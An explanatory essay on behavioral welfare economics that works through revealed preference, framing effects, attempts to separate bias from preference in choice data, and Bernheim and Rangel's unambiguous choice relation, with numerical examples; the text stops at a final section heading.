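# Separating bias from preference in behavioral welfare economics

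## Why can an economist not simply read preferences off choices?

Welfare economics judges whether a policy, a price or a rule leaves people better or worse off. Behavioral economics studies how people actually decide, including how wording, timing and attention affect their decisions. Behavioral welfare economics combines the two. It starts from the problem that economists have long measured what is good for people by what they choose, yet people's choices change with circumstances that seem to have nothing to do with what is good for them.

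Economists have long used a method called revealed preference: if a person chooses x when y was available, they infer that the person ranks x above y. Paul Samuelson laid its foundations in 1938. The method is appealing because it replaces a hard question with an easier one. The economist Douglas Bernheim illustrated this in 2016 with a woman named Norma, who will eat a salad instead of a sandwich because of some policy. Whether this makes her better off seems like a matter of opinion, but an economist can find out whether she would choose the salad by offering her both. If she would, the economist counts her as better off.

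One reason to defer to Norma is that it is her life, and another is that nobody else has direct access to how she feels. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, also separates some grounds for deference that people tend to conflate: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may make for better government even if some of them are mistaken, or a person's choice may carry authority of its own. The difference matters when there is evidence of error, because someone who defers to choice for its own sake has less reason to care that it is a poor proxy for well-being.

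### From choices to a ranking

A single lunch choice gives an economist one comparison, but judging policies in general requires a whole ranking. That ranking must be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options (ties are allowed), and transitive, meaning that someone who ranks cherries above blueberries and blueberries above strawberries also ranks cherries above strawberries. Daniel Hausman's chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates why with options written on lined paper, better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Completeness ensures that every option has a row, and transitivity ensures that no option needs two. Numbering the rows in any way that gives higher rows higher numbers produces a utility function. Utility in this sense only marks an option's position in the ranking and doesn't measure pleasure. No such numbering exists unless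 the ranking has both properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes.

Choices yield a ranking of this kind only if they are consistent. The usual condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. In its simplest form, it requires that if Norma picks x and not y from one menu that contains both, she never picks y from another menu that contains both. Schenone (2023) points out that the axiom makes the inferred ranking complete and transitive, and also ensures that the ranking reproduces the choices the economist started from. A choice between two options then determines how they compare on every larger menu as well.

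Shopping data can be used to test directly whether a person's choices fit a single preference ranking. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and Norma buys two apples and four pears for $10. She could have bought four apples and two pears for $8, so her choice reveals that she ranks the first basket higher. The next week the prices swap, and she buys four apples and two pears for $10, although her earlier basket would now cost $8. No ranking on which more fruit is better fits both weeks. The neuroscience paper *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* sets out the general version of the test, which follows such comparisons through chains of purchases. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat shows that a set of purchases passes exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it.

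Consistent choices are weaker evidence of preference than they seem. Bernheim mentions a result that a person who chooses by running down a fixed checklist satisfies the weak axiom, even with no underlying objective. A person who holds the same false belief every day can also be perfectly consistent. Hausman's chapter points out that someone can prefer x to y and still take y when both are on offer, because she wrongly thinks x is not among the options. An economist needs consistent choices to build a ranking, but their consistency doesn't show that the ranking tracks what is good for the person.

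### What standard welfare economics takes for granted

To get from consistent choices to welfare, one has to believe something about people. Bernheim finds three premises in the standard approach:

1. Each person is the best judge of their own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern those judgments.
3. Those preferences guide choices, because people who choose are trying to benefit themselves.

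The economist can leave it to Norma whether to care about pleasure, achievement or the state of the world, so these premises don't require a theory of the good life. But they assume that she has settled views and acts on them.

*Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) describes two critiques of the premises, both based on behavioral findings. The fallibility critique challenges the claim that people judge their own welfare best, since perhaps they do not, or cannot, reliably exercise good judgment. The consistency critique starts from the finding that choices shift with apparently irrelevant features of the situation, which implies that either the person has no stable preferences or preferences and choices are only loosely linked. Much of the later argument in the field arises because the same evidence fits both diagnoses.

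The old consensus, as the economist Robert Sugden (2022) describes it in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, was that preferences are complete, consistent, independent of context and revealed in choice. Research on behavior has since shown that these assumptions cannot all hold. The strategy Sugden examines keeps the first three and drops the claim that choices reliably reveal preferences. Bernheim instead continues to defer, with qualifications, to people's own judgments, but drops the assumption that a single stable ranking lies behind them.

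### Putting a price on better and worse

Policy analysts usually need to know whether people gain or lose and by how much, and revealed preference supplies both. Suppose Norma would pay up to $5 for her first coffee of the week, $4 for a second, $3 for a third and $2 for a fourth. At a price of $2.50 she buys three. Her consumer surplus is the most she would have paid for those three cups minus what she does pay. That is $2.50 on the first cup, $1.50 on the second and $0.50 on the third, or $4.50 in all.

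Now the price rises to $3.50. She buys two cups, and her surplus falls to $2.00. The compensating variation is the smallest payment that would make her willing to take the payment and the new price over the old price. It is $2.50, because she pays $1 more for each of the two cups she still buys and loses the $0.50 of surplus on the cup she gives up. This equals her loss of consumer surplus here because the extra money does not change how many coffees she wants. Economists call this condition the absence of income effects, and Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use it in *Beyond Revealed Preference* when they equate the two measures.

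If the extra dollar is a tax, the government collects $2.00 while Norma loses $2.50, and nobody receives the other fifty cents. Economists call this deadweight loss, and they add it up over millions of buyers to compare one tax with another. On the standard view, they only need to know how purchases respond to price. Bernheim and Taubinsky stress how much of public economics relies on this, because revealed preference lets an economist work out the welfare effects of taxes, unemployment benefits or savings incentives from a few measurable responses. Giving it up would be a substantial loss. But the $5, $4 and $3 in the example came from watching what Norma buys at each price. If something other than the value of coffee affects her purchases, an economist can still do the calculation, but the result won't correctly measure the tax's effect on her welfare.

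### Frames, and the two rankings an analyst must keep apart

A frame is a feature of the choice situation that can change behavior but that the analyst assumes has no effect on the person's welfare. Bernheim and Rangel call it an "ancillary condition", and their examples include the order or manner of presentation, the salience of a default and when the person decides. In an example from Bernheim, Norman orders lunch for a meeting a week away. He may pick the salad if someone asks him at one o'clock, just after he has eaten, and the sandwich if someone asks at four, when he is hungry. The frame is the hour at which he is asked, since the meals on offer and the day he will eat are the same in both cases.

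A choice reversal occurs when a person chooses differently from the same options under a different frame. If C(X, f) is what the person picks from the set of options X under frame f, a reversal means that C(X, f) differs from C(X, f′). Many writers call this a "preference reversal", but Bernheim and Rangel avoid the phrase for the sake of precision. Seeing a choice change does not establish whether any preference changed with it.

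Calling the time of ordering a "frame" assumes that Norman doesn't care about it, and perhaps he does. In that case, "salad ordered at one" and "salad ordered at four" are different goods, and his choices are consistent. But the same reasoning can explain away every anomaly. Hausman's chapter shows how someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x can escape the charge of intransitivity if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options. If options are described that finely, each appears in only one decision, so no choice is a guide to any other.

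Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating an option's description from its frame by imagining a planner who chooses on the person's behalf. If the planner must choose between a red car and a green one, color means the same whoever chooses, so it belongs to the description of the car. "Chosen by Norman at four o'clock" changes its meaning when the planner takes over, so it belongs to the frame. Hunger while eating is a separate case because it affects the experience of the meal, and they count it as relevant to welfare. This is a convention for keeping choice useful, and they admit that other analysts may make the distinction differently.

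Calling something a frame also doesn't settle which choice was right. Sugden imagines a competition winner who can take €100 for sure or a fifty-fifty chance of €250 or nothing. She can think of both prizes as gains, or think of herself as already €100 richer and now risking it. The gamble looks more attractive if she thinks of both prizes as gains. Sugden thinks it is a mistake to ask which view is correct, much as it would be with an ambiguous drawing.

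A last distinction is between decision utility and normative preference. Decision utility is the function a person acts as if they maximize, biases included. A normative preference is the ranking an analyst uses to judge the person's welfare. Often there is no reason to separate them. When a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, see no reason to second-guess her. They are much less sure about a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, since workers in surveys rate such stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. A decision utility with a strong taste for the employer's stock would predict her investments well, but it would be a bad guide to her interests if that taste comes from a mistake about risk. So a good fit to behavior cannot by itself justify a normative preference,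 and the analyst has to state what further grounds support it.

### Three cases where the step fails

Some shoppers decide what to buy based only on the shelf price, which leaves out the sales tax that the cashier adds at the till.

Suppose, as before, that Norma's third coffee is worth $3 to her, and that its shelf price is $2.90 plus a 10 percent tax. She buys it and pays $3.19. The standard inference is that the coffee is worth at least $3.19 to her, but she has lost 19 cents on it. Her taste for coffee may be sound and stable. She chose according to her preferences but acted on the shelf price, overlooking the tax. A demand curve built from such purchases overstates what buyers gain.

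Pension defaults are a second case. Some employers enroll new staff in a retirement savings plan only if they ask to join, while others enroll them automatically and let them opt out.

Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that switched from opt-in to automatic enrollment in a savings plan. Six months after hire, 25 to 43 percent of employees had joined under the opt-in rule, compared with 86 to 96 percent under automatic enrollment. An economist who took both sets of figures at face value would conclude that most employees preferred to stay out of the plan, and then that nearly all preferred to be in it. The figures come from different groups of new hires, so they don't show any individual employee changing their choice. But participation rose by at least 50 percentage points at every company, so if the groups were otherwise alike, the default determined the outcome for at least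 half of the employees. Some may have meant to switch but kept putting it off, and others may have taken the default as advice. In either case, staying with the default doesn't reflect a considered ranking of saving against spending.

The third is a plan that a person abandons when the time comes to carry it out. Someone decides that next week she will start a task that takes effort immediately and brings benefits later, but when the week comes, she does not start it.

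In an example from Beshears and colleagues, the effort lowers utility by 4 units and the benefit, one period later, raises it by 6. Suppose the person gives half weight to everything that is not immediate, which is a simple form of what economists call present bias. Ahead of time, she halves both numbers, to 2 and 3, and the task looks worth a net gain of 1. On the day itself, the effort counts in full while the benefit still counts for half, so she compares 4 with 3 and gives up. She may understand the task perfectly on both occasions. Her decision utility ranks the task above doing nothing at the earlier date and below it at the later one, so her choice depends on when she makes it.

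Anyone who wants to keep choice as the guide to welfare therefore has to answer two questions, and Bernheim builds his own framework around them. The first is which choices count. An economist might exclude Norma's third coffee because she had the price wrong. The second is what to do when the choices that count still conflict, as they do for the person with the task, who wasn't mistaken about anything and chose both to do it and not to do it.

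## Can choice data alone separate a bias from a preference?

One way to decide which choices to trust is to model how choices go wrong, an approach Bernheim calls behavioral revealed preference. Economists write a model in which a preference and a distortion together produce choices, estimate both from behavior, and then judge welfare by the preference alone. If they could establish that a coffee buyer ignores sales tax entirely, for example, they could use even her mistaken purchases to help estimate what coffee is worth to her.

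Bernheim lists three things that a model of this kind must assume before any data come in: what people care about, whether each person has one set of preferences or several competing ones, and how preferences turn into choices. The method is only as good as these assumptions, so it matters how much of a welfare conclusion comes from them and how much from the choice data.

### Bets on a fair coin

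The method works well for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows how to recover both the beliefs and the tastes of someone who commits this fallacy.

They first measure her belief that the coin will land tails. She names a number q between 0 and 1, and then a random draw produces another number, r. If r is below q, she gets a bet that pays $1 with probability 1 − r if tails comes up. Otherwise she gets a bet that pays $1 with probability r if heads comes up. If she thinks tails has probability p, the tails bet gives her a p(1 − r) chance of the dollar and the heads bet gives her a (1 − p)r chance. The tails bet is better exactly when r is below p, so her best answer is q = p. Suppose she names 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails. The coin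 is fair, so her belief after each run is wrong.

Kőszegi and Rabin compare two people, Fiona and Giles, who choose between gambles that pay one sum if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Giles always chooses as if he weights heads and tails equally and values each payoff at its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Fiona does the same before any flips, but after six heads her choices fit a weight of 0.45 on heads and 0.55 on tails.

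Suppose gamble A pays $81 on heads and $144 on tails, while gamble B pays $144 on heads and $90.25 on tails. After six heads, Fiona's weights give A a score of 0.45 × 9 + 0.55 × 12 = 10.65 and B a score of 0.45 × 12 + 0.55 × 9.5 = 10.625, so she takes A. At the true odds, A scores 10.5 and B scores 10.75. Squaring these scores gives the sum of money she would value as much as each gamble, which is $110.25 for A and $115.56 for B, so her mistake costs her $5.31. She and Giles have the same attitude to risk, even though they choose differently.

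Bernheim observes that fitting a model like this usually amounts to identifying the decisions that reveal preferences without distortion. For Fiona, those are the gambles she faces before any flips.

An economist who knows about the fallacy can also use it to infer how Fiona ranks goods when the ranking isn't obvious. Suppose that after six heads she would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse, but after six tails she would rather get blueberries on heads and huckleberries on tails. Her choice seems to flip because she expects each run to break. Both times, she assigns blueberries to the outcome she thinks is more likely, so she must like them more than huckleberries.

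Knowing a person's mistake can show that she would be better off with options she might turn down. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin consider someone who has just seen a coin land heads three times and wrongly thinks tails is now more likely. She can choose between a gamble that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails and one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second, which pays $102.50 on average. With a fresh coin, she could choose between $120 on heads and $89 on tails, or $84 on heads and $120 on tails. Both gambles are slightly worse than before, but she now picks the better of the two, which pays $104.50 on average. If she could choose between the coins, she might still stay with the old one, because its gambles pay slightly more and its next flip seems more predictable to her.

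### What the coin example takes for granted

These conclusions require the economist to know the true odds. Noor and Payró (2026), in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy*, do not assume that the tosses follow any objective process when they define a belief that runs tend to reverse. Under their definition, a person can hold this belief without being wrong. The economist can infer from Fiona's bets that she expects tails, but needs facts about the coin to show that she is mistaken.

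The economist must also assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails. If a dollar won on tails is worth m times a dollar won on heads, her best answer in the betting procedure becomes q = pm/(pm + 1 − p). An answer of 0.55 could then come from someone who thinks tails has a 55 percent chance and values all dollars equally, or from someone who knows the coin is fair but enjoys a win on tails about 22 percent more than a win on heads. Explaining all three of her answers this way would also require assuming that her taste reverses after six tails and disappears when she has seen no flips.

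The bets don't rule this out. Kőszegi and Rabin reject it because such preferences would be "wacky," and because the gambler's fallacy also helps to explain behavior in other settings. That seems right, but it is a judgment about which theory is credible, and it doesn't follow from the bets alone. The judgment is harder in other cases. An investor who owns shares is poorer after a crash, so an extra dollar is worth more to her then. She may bet on a crash for that reason alone, even if she doesn't think one is likely.

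Kőszegi and Rabin accept that their method relies on assumptions that behavior cannot test, but they argue that standard welfare economics does too. For example, a person who always shares when she can may be glad of the opportunity, or she may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the option. Her choices are the same in both cases. They conclude that economists should ask which untestable assumptions are reasonable, whether or not those economists think people make mistakes.

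### One model with opposite welfare rankings

Judging what is reasonable is harder when economists disagree about which part of a model represents the person's preferences. In an example from Bernheim, a person considers only the options x in a menu X that meet a threshold, u(x) ≥ t, and then picks the one with the highest value of another function, s(x).

Suppose a cafeteria serves pasta, salad and cake, and the threshold is 4. Cake falls below the threshold, so the diner takes pasta whenever it is available, and takes salad if the only other dish is cake.

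| Dish | s | u | Rank if u is utility | Rank if s is utility | Rank inferred directly from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pasta | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Salad | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

One economist says that u measures utility and s measures salience, or how much a dish catches the eye. On this reading, the diner settles for the most eye-catching dish that is good enough, and misses the salad she would enjoy most. Another economist says that u measures salience and s measures utility. The diner then picks the dish she likes most among those she notices, and misses cake, her favorite overall, because it isn't prominent enough for her to notice.

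Suppose the cafeteria stops serving pasta. Both economists predict that the diner will switch to salad. The first thinks her utility, u, rises from 5 to 8, and the second thinks her utility, s, falls from 6 to 2. Bernheim adds a third reading, in which she cares about both s and u and struggles to reconcile them. If s has weight w and u has weight 1 − w, losing the pasta changes her welfare by 3 − 7w, so she gains only if w is below 3/7.

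Offering her more menus won't show which of the three economists is right, because they all expect the same choice from every menu. The perfect consistency of her choices doesn't help either. Ordinary revealed preference would rank pasta first, but pasta doesn't come first on either of the opposing readings, or for any value of w. Bernheim considers asking people how they feel, which could help if their answers tracked only one of the two functions. He expects the answers to track both, since attractive options tend to be more salient.

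### Different models of the same choices

The economists in the cafeteria example agree about how the diner chooses. Economists often disagree even about that, and different models of the same behavior can imply opposite policies.

Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics and would choose to do so now. During labor, she chooses anesthetics. One explanation is projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much one's preferences will change when one's circumstances do. If she couldn't imagine how bad the pain would be, her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Another explanation is that she lacks self-control and can't follow through on her wish to go without anesthetics once the pain begins. In that case, the best policy would hold her to her earlier choice.

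More evidence about behavior could settle this dispute, unlike the one over s and u, because the two models make different predictions about other choices. Under projection bias, what people expect to want later should depend on how they feel now. Kőszegi and Rabin point to an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues (2002), in which long-time heroin addicts put a money value on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who were satiated when asked offered significantly less than addicts who were deprived, although the dose would come at the same time and in the same circumstances. It is hard to see why a self-control problem would produce that difference.

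Bernheim doubts that tests like this will often eliminate a theory, since economists can usually adjust it to fit the results. His example is the claim that taxi drivers stop work once they reach a daily income target. Supporters of this claim count it as a success for reference-dependent preferences, the theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. But the theory predicts this behavior only if the reference point applies to income and drivers judge each day separately. If the reference point applies to leisure instead, drivers will typically work more on days when they earn more per hour, so the theory can fit either finding.

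### Inferring preferences when people overlook options

Economists can narrow the range of possible preferences by assuming more about how a bias works. Research on limited attention shows how much they need to assume.

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that a person has a fixed ranking of the options and picks the best one she notices. It also assumes that removing an option she overlooks doesn't change which other options she notices.

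This condition can reveal a preference even when choices are inconsistent. Suppose Norma picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. When all three are available, she picks the apple, but when the pear is removed, she switches to the plum. If she had overlooked the pear, removing it would not have changed her choice. So she noticed the pear and still took the apple, which means she prefers the apple to the pear.

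The plum could still come anywhere in her ranking. It may be her favorite fruit, which she overlooks when there is a pear, or her least favorite, which she chooses over an apple only because she doesn't notice the apple. Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion that would rank the pear above the plum, because she never picks the plum when a pear is available. Masatlioglu and colleagues warn that welfare judgments made without specifying how the person chooses can be misleading.

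Their model also cannot identify any preferences when a person's choices are consistent. The diner in the cafeteria might notice only the dish she takes from each menu. That would satisfy their condition and fit any ranking of the three dishes.

A different assumption about attention leads to a different conclusion about Norma. Suppose large menus overwhelm her, so she notices an item on a smaller menu whenever she notices it on a larger one. She noticed the apple among three fruits, so she must also have noticed it when the only other fruit was the plum. Since she took the plum, she ranks it above the apple. The pear could now rank anywhere.

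In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) use a computer search to list every version of three models that fits these four choices. They find 11 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention under the first assumption, and 6 under the assumption that large menus overwhelm her. Another 12 versions come from a model of shortlisting, in which she eliminates options by one criterion and chooses among the rest by another. An economist could also try other models. In *Limited attention and models of choice*, Carpentiere and Petralia (2025) show that many models of choice are equivalent to special cases of limited attention.

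To reduce the number of combinations, Akgün and Gerasimou favor those closer to rational choice. If two combinations have the same ranking, they discard the one in which the person notices less. This narrows down what Norma notices, leaving 3 of her 11 combinations. But the rule only compares combinations that share a ranking, so all three of the original rankings survive and her preference remains unsettled.

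They also applied the rule to an experiment in which people chose among four knitted dresses. Of the 277 participants, 82 made choices that no single ranking could explain. The model from Masatlioglu and colleagues perfectly fitted the choices of 75 of these people, but on average about 1,900 versions of the model fitted each person. The rule cut this average to about eight, and it left two people with only one version each.

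The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model also fitted 37 percent of simulated participants who chose at random. In a second experiment, with five ponchos and choices from only 16 of the 26 possible menus, it fitted every simulated participant. Akgün and Gerasimou got more definite answers by treating the inconsistent participants as rational choosers who had made mistakes, usually one or two. This typically left one ranking per person. A single ranking is more useful for judging welfare, but it depends on treating the choices that don't fit as mistakes.

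### Inferring the cost of a price rise

With stronger assumptions, an economist can measure welfare using ordinary sales data. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, considers shoppers who decide whether to buy a single good. Each shopper notices the good only if its price is below a personal threshold. Everyone notices the good when it is free, and all shoppers have the same income and preferences, so differences in what they buy come only from attention. If at least some shoppers notice the good at every price, the lowest price at which nobody buys it equals its value to each shopper.

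Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers buy the good at $4, 40 buy it at $6, and sales fall steadily to zero at $10. How much does a price rise from $4 to $6 cost them?

The usual approach is a random utility model, which explains differences in choices by differences in taste. On that model, the 20 shoppers who stop buying value the good at between $4 and $6. They lose about $1 each on average, and the 40 who keep buying lose $2 each, so the total loss is $100. On Patel's assumptions, all the shoppers value the good at $10. The 20 who stop buying do so because they no longer consider it, and they lose $6 each. The 40 who keep buying still lose $2 each, so the total loss is $200.

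The sales figures are the same in both calculations. Patel proves that whenever choices fit a random utility model in which income doesn't affect demand for the good, they also fit the model of price-based attention. Where both models fit, the random utility model gives the lower estimate of the harm from a price rise. So Patel's method identifies welfare without surveys or experiments, but only if shoppers share the same preferences. Patel acknowledges that real consumers probably differ in both tastes and attention.

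### A bias by assumption

The same issue arises when economists add a single parameter for bias to a larger model. Bhattacharya and Makiranta's *Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) studies applications to the University of Cambridge, where applicants choose one college and their chance of an offer falls as more people apply to it. The main analysis assumes that applicants judge these chances correctly. An extension lets applicants treat a true chance O as exp(−(−ln O)^γ), which equals O when γ is 1. When γ is 0.7, they treat a 10 percent chance as about 17 percent and a 50 percent chance as about 46 percent.

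Suppose an applicant values a place at one college at 3.5 and a place at another at 1, and has a 10 percent chance of an offer from the first and a 50 percent chance from the second. At the true odds, the second college has the higher expected payoff, 0.5 against 0.35. If she weights the odds with γ at 0.7, the first college comes out ahead, at about 0.58 against 0.46, and she applies there. Bhattacharya and Makiranta treat γ as a cognitive distortion and judge welfare at the true odds, so on their account she gives up 30 percent of the expected payoff she could have had.

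But she may know the odds and like a long shot, perhaps because she would regret never having tried. Then the same curve describes her preferences, and she loses nothing by applying to the first college. Cambridge publishes past acceptance rates, so we can't assume that applicants don't know the odds.

Bhattacharya and Makiranta prove that differences in offer rates across subjects can identify γ, although they don't report an estimate of it. Their proof shows that choices can determine the shape of the curve, given the rest of the model, but not whether the curve reflects a mistake. They suggest using estimates of γ to decide where to aim information campaigns. Such a campaign could help applicants who have the odds wrong, but those who knowingly chose a long shot would have no error to correct.

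## What follows if conflicting choices all count?

The methods described so far require an economist to decide which part of a person's behavior is bias and which is preference. Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to judge welfare without making that decision. The economist accepts conflicting choices, but ranks one option above another only when the person's choices between the two never conflict.

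Norman, for example, orders the salad at one o'clock and the sandwich at four. Suppose he never picks the soup at either hour when the salad or the sandwich is available. An economist can't tell from these choices whether the salad or the sandwich is better for him. But she can conclude that both are better for him than the soup, even without knowing why the hour matters.

### The unambiguous choice relation

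Bernheim and Rangel define a choice situation as a menu X together with a frame f. The economist may have observed what the person picks in that situation, or may predict it from a theory of behavior. The welfare-relevant domain is the set of situations that the economist accepts as guides to welfare. The economist can include every situation the theory covers or leave some out, for example because the person misread the options.

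They separate the menu from the frame with the planner test described earlier. Under this test, responsibility for a decision counts as part of the frame because it passes to whoever makes the decision, so the analyst assumes that it doesn't affect the person's welfare. Bernheim points out that this assumption can be wrong for someone who shares only out of guilt, and who might be happier if another person gave her everything.

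The unambiguous choice relation, P*, ranks x above y if the domain contains no situation in which x is available and the person picks y. The person may sometimes pick a third option instead of x. If Norman picks the sandwich from a menu of all three dishes, that choice is consistent with ranking the salad above the soup. When a person's choices all fit a single ranking, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

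### Why the ranking never runs in a circle

Norma's fruit choices from the discussion of attention follow the same pattern as an example from Bernheim and Rangel. She picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum, and a plum over an apple. When all three are available, she picks the apple.

An economist who looked only at Norma's choices from pairs would count it as an improvement to replace her plum with a pear, the pear with an apple, and the apple with a plum, which would leave her with the fruit she started with. P* avoids this cycle because it also uses her choice from all three fruits. She picks the apple from that menu but the plum when offered only the apple and the plum, so P* doesn't rank those two. It still ranks the apple above the pear and the pear above the plum. P* is therefore not transitive, but it has no cycle.

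The same reasoning works for any number of options. Suppose some options formed a circle in which each ranked above the next under P*, and the person faced a menu made up of all of them. Every option on the menu would rank below another one there, and by the definition of P* she never picks an option when one ranked above it is available. She therefore couldn't pick anything, which contradicts the assumption that she picks something from every menu. So no such circle can exist.

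Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 1 extends this result to chains in which some options are only "at least as good" as the next, meaning that when both are available, the person is never willing to pick the second unless she is also willing to pick the first. Such a chain can't return to its starting point if at least one of its links is a strict P* ranking.

The proof works only if the domain includes every finite menu under at least one frame. Without Norma's choice from all three fruits, P* would rank the apple above the pear, the pear above the plum and the plum above the apple. Every fruit would then be worse than another, so the economist could recommend none of them. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein, who independently developed a similar notation in *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), also considered a relation that ranks x above y only if x is chosen over y under every frame. As Bernheim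 and Rangel describe it, that relation uses only choices from pairs, so it would produce a circle for Norma even if her choice from all three fruits were included.

Because P* has no circles, every finite menu has at least one option that P* ranks nothing above. A menu may have several such options, including some that the person never picks from it. For example, Norma takes the plum when only the apple and the plum are available, but P* ranks neither above the other.

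Bernheim and Rangel defend this with an example loosely based on an experiment about jam. A shopper picks strawberry over any other single flavor, and over buying nothing, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavors. Buying nothing may be best for her when there are thirty, since that is what she chooses, or strawberry may be best and the large display overwhelms her. Her choices fit both explanations, and P* rules out neither option.

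### Why this criterion and not another

A welfare criterion overrules a choice if it ranks another available option above the one the person picked. By definition, P* never does this within the domain. A criterion that ranks nothing also never overrules a choice, but it would be useless. Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 2 shows that, of all the criteria that never overrule a choice, P* makes the most comparisons.

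Suppose a rival criterion ranks x above y and P* does not. Then the domain must contain a situation in which the person picked y while x was available, and the rival overrules that choice. So any criterion that never overrules a choice in this way can only make rankings that P* already makes.

Bernheim's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) gives a stronger result. It shows that P* is the only criterion that has no cycles, ranks x above y whenever the person never picks y with x available, and never ranks another available option above one the person picked. The second requirement makes a criterion include every P* ranking, and the third prevents it from adding any others.

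Someone who thinks a few odd choices should count for less than many ordinary ones will reject the third requirement. Bernheim's defense is that the economist should already have excluded a choice from the domain if there was any evidence that it was a mistake. The second requirement assumes that a consistent pattern is a good guide, which may be false for people like the guilty sharer and the cafeteria diner.

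### One person as several selves

Sometimes a person's choices are consistent within each frame and conflict only between frames. Economists often describe such a person as several "selves", each with its own utility function, and count a change as an improvement only if every self gains. At one o'clock Norman ranks the salad first, the sandwich second and the soup third. At four he ranks the sandwich first and the salad second, so his two selves agree only that the soup is worst.

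Theorem 3 shows that P* gives exactly the rankings that all the selves share, provided that every menu can occur under every frame. If all the selves rank x above y, none of them ever picks y when x is available. Conversely, if the person never picks y when x is available, they pick x from the menu containing only x and y under every frame, so every self must rank x above y.

An economist can therefore use the unanimity rule without believing that Norman's mind contains several decision makers. But Theorem 3 requires every menu to be available under every frame, so it doesn't apply to the standard model of present bias. In that model, the frame is the date of the decision, and some menus are available only on some dates. For example, nobody can decide in the afternoon what to eat that morning.

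### A range of values in place of a single number

Policy analysts usually need amounts of money as well as rankings. In an example from Bernheim, Norman has two football tickets. The lowest price he would accept for them ranges from $50 to $60, depending on the frame. Under every frame, he would sell at $65 and keep the tickets at $45. At $55, his decision depends on the frame. So the tickets are worth between $50 and $60 to him.

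Bernheim and Rangel turn this idea into two versions of the compensating variation. The upper one is the payment above which a person always picks the new situation plus the payment over the old situation. The lower one is the payment below which she always picks the old situation. If a rule prevents Norman from using or selling his tickets, the upper compensating variation is $60 and the lower is $50. A rule that lets him keep them at a cost of $45 is worthwhile on this measure, and one that costs $65 is not. At a cost of $55, his choices don't determine whether the rule is worthwhile.

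The same approach extends consumer surplus to cases where choices conflict. Suppose Norma's valuations of coffee depend on an anchor, a number someone happens to mention before she decides. A high anchor raises what she would pay for each cup by 10 percent, and a low anchor lowers it by 10 percent. Her third cup, worth $3 in the earlier example, is now worth between $2.70 and $3.30.

When the price rises from $2.50 to $3.50, she goes from three cups to two under either anchor. As before, she pays $2 more in total for the cups she still buys, but the surplus she loses on the third is now between $0.20 and $0.80. Her total loss is therefore between $2.20 and $2.80, compared with $2.50 when no anchor affected her. In general, when there are no income effects, the loss is

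(p₁ − p₀)z₁ + the area between the demand curve and p₀, from z₁ to z₀,

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new prices, and z₀ and z₁ are the quantities she buys before and after. The highest demand curve that any frame produces gives the upper figure, and the lowest gives the lower figure. The economist can be sure that the price rise hurts Norma, and knows roughly by how much, without deciding which anchor reveals what coffee is really worth to her.

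### Changing only the frame

Suppose instead that the price stays at $3 and only the anchor changes, from high to low. Norma now buys two cups instead of three. She gives up a cup worth between $2.70 and $3.30 and keeps $3, so the effect on her is between a loss of 30 cents and a gain of 30 cents.

The range for a pure change of frame always includes zero. The menu is the same under both frames, so if Norma picks a different option under each, both options were available each time. Neither option can therefore rank above the other under P*.

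This is a severe limit, because many behavioral policies change only the frame. If an employer switches from opt-in to automatic enrollment, and a worker joins the pension plan as a result, P* can't show whether the switch helped her as long as her choices under both defaults count. To judge whether it did, the economist needs a reason to exclude one of those choices.

Bernheim and Rangel also show that competitive markets are efficient in a weak sense when all choices count, for almost any pattern of consumer behavior. Suppose everyone would unambiguously choose some other allocation over what they get in the market. Each person's share of it must cost more than they can afford, because otherwise they could have bought it when they chose something else. Together, these shares would cost more than the goods people started with plus firms' most profitable output, so firms can't produce them.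 The theorem offers limited reassurance, because the choices of confused buyers also count, so a market in which sellers confuse buyers could still be efficient in this sense.

### When inconsistencies are small

If anchors moved Norma's valuations by only 1 percent in either direction, her loss from the price rise would be between $2.47 and $2.53. As the effect of the anchors shrinks to nothing, both figures approach the standard answer of $2.50. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that as a person's choices approach those of a consumer with a stable utility function, the P* rankings and both compensating variations approach the standard ones. Economists can therefore adopt the framework before they agree on how serious the inconsistencies are, since minor ones would change the standard results very little.

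"Closer" here means that in every menu and under every frame, what the person picks must be near what the standard consumer would pick. Buying slightly too much coffee under one anchor is a small departure. If Norman picks the salad under 999 frames and the sandwich under one, his departure is rare but not small, because the sandwich is not close to the salad. That one choice prevents P* from ranking the two.

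### How often are the choices too contradictory to use?

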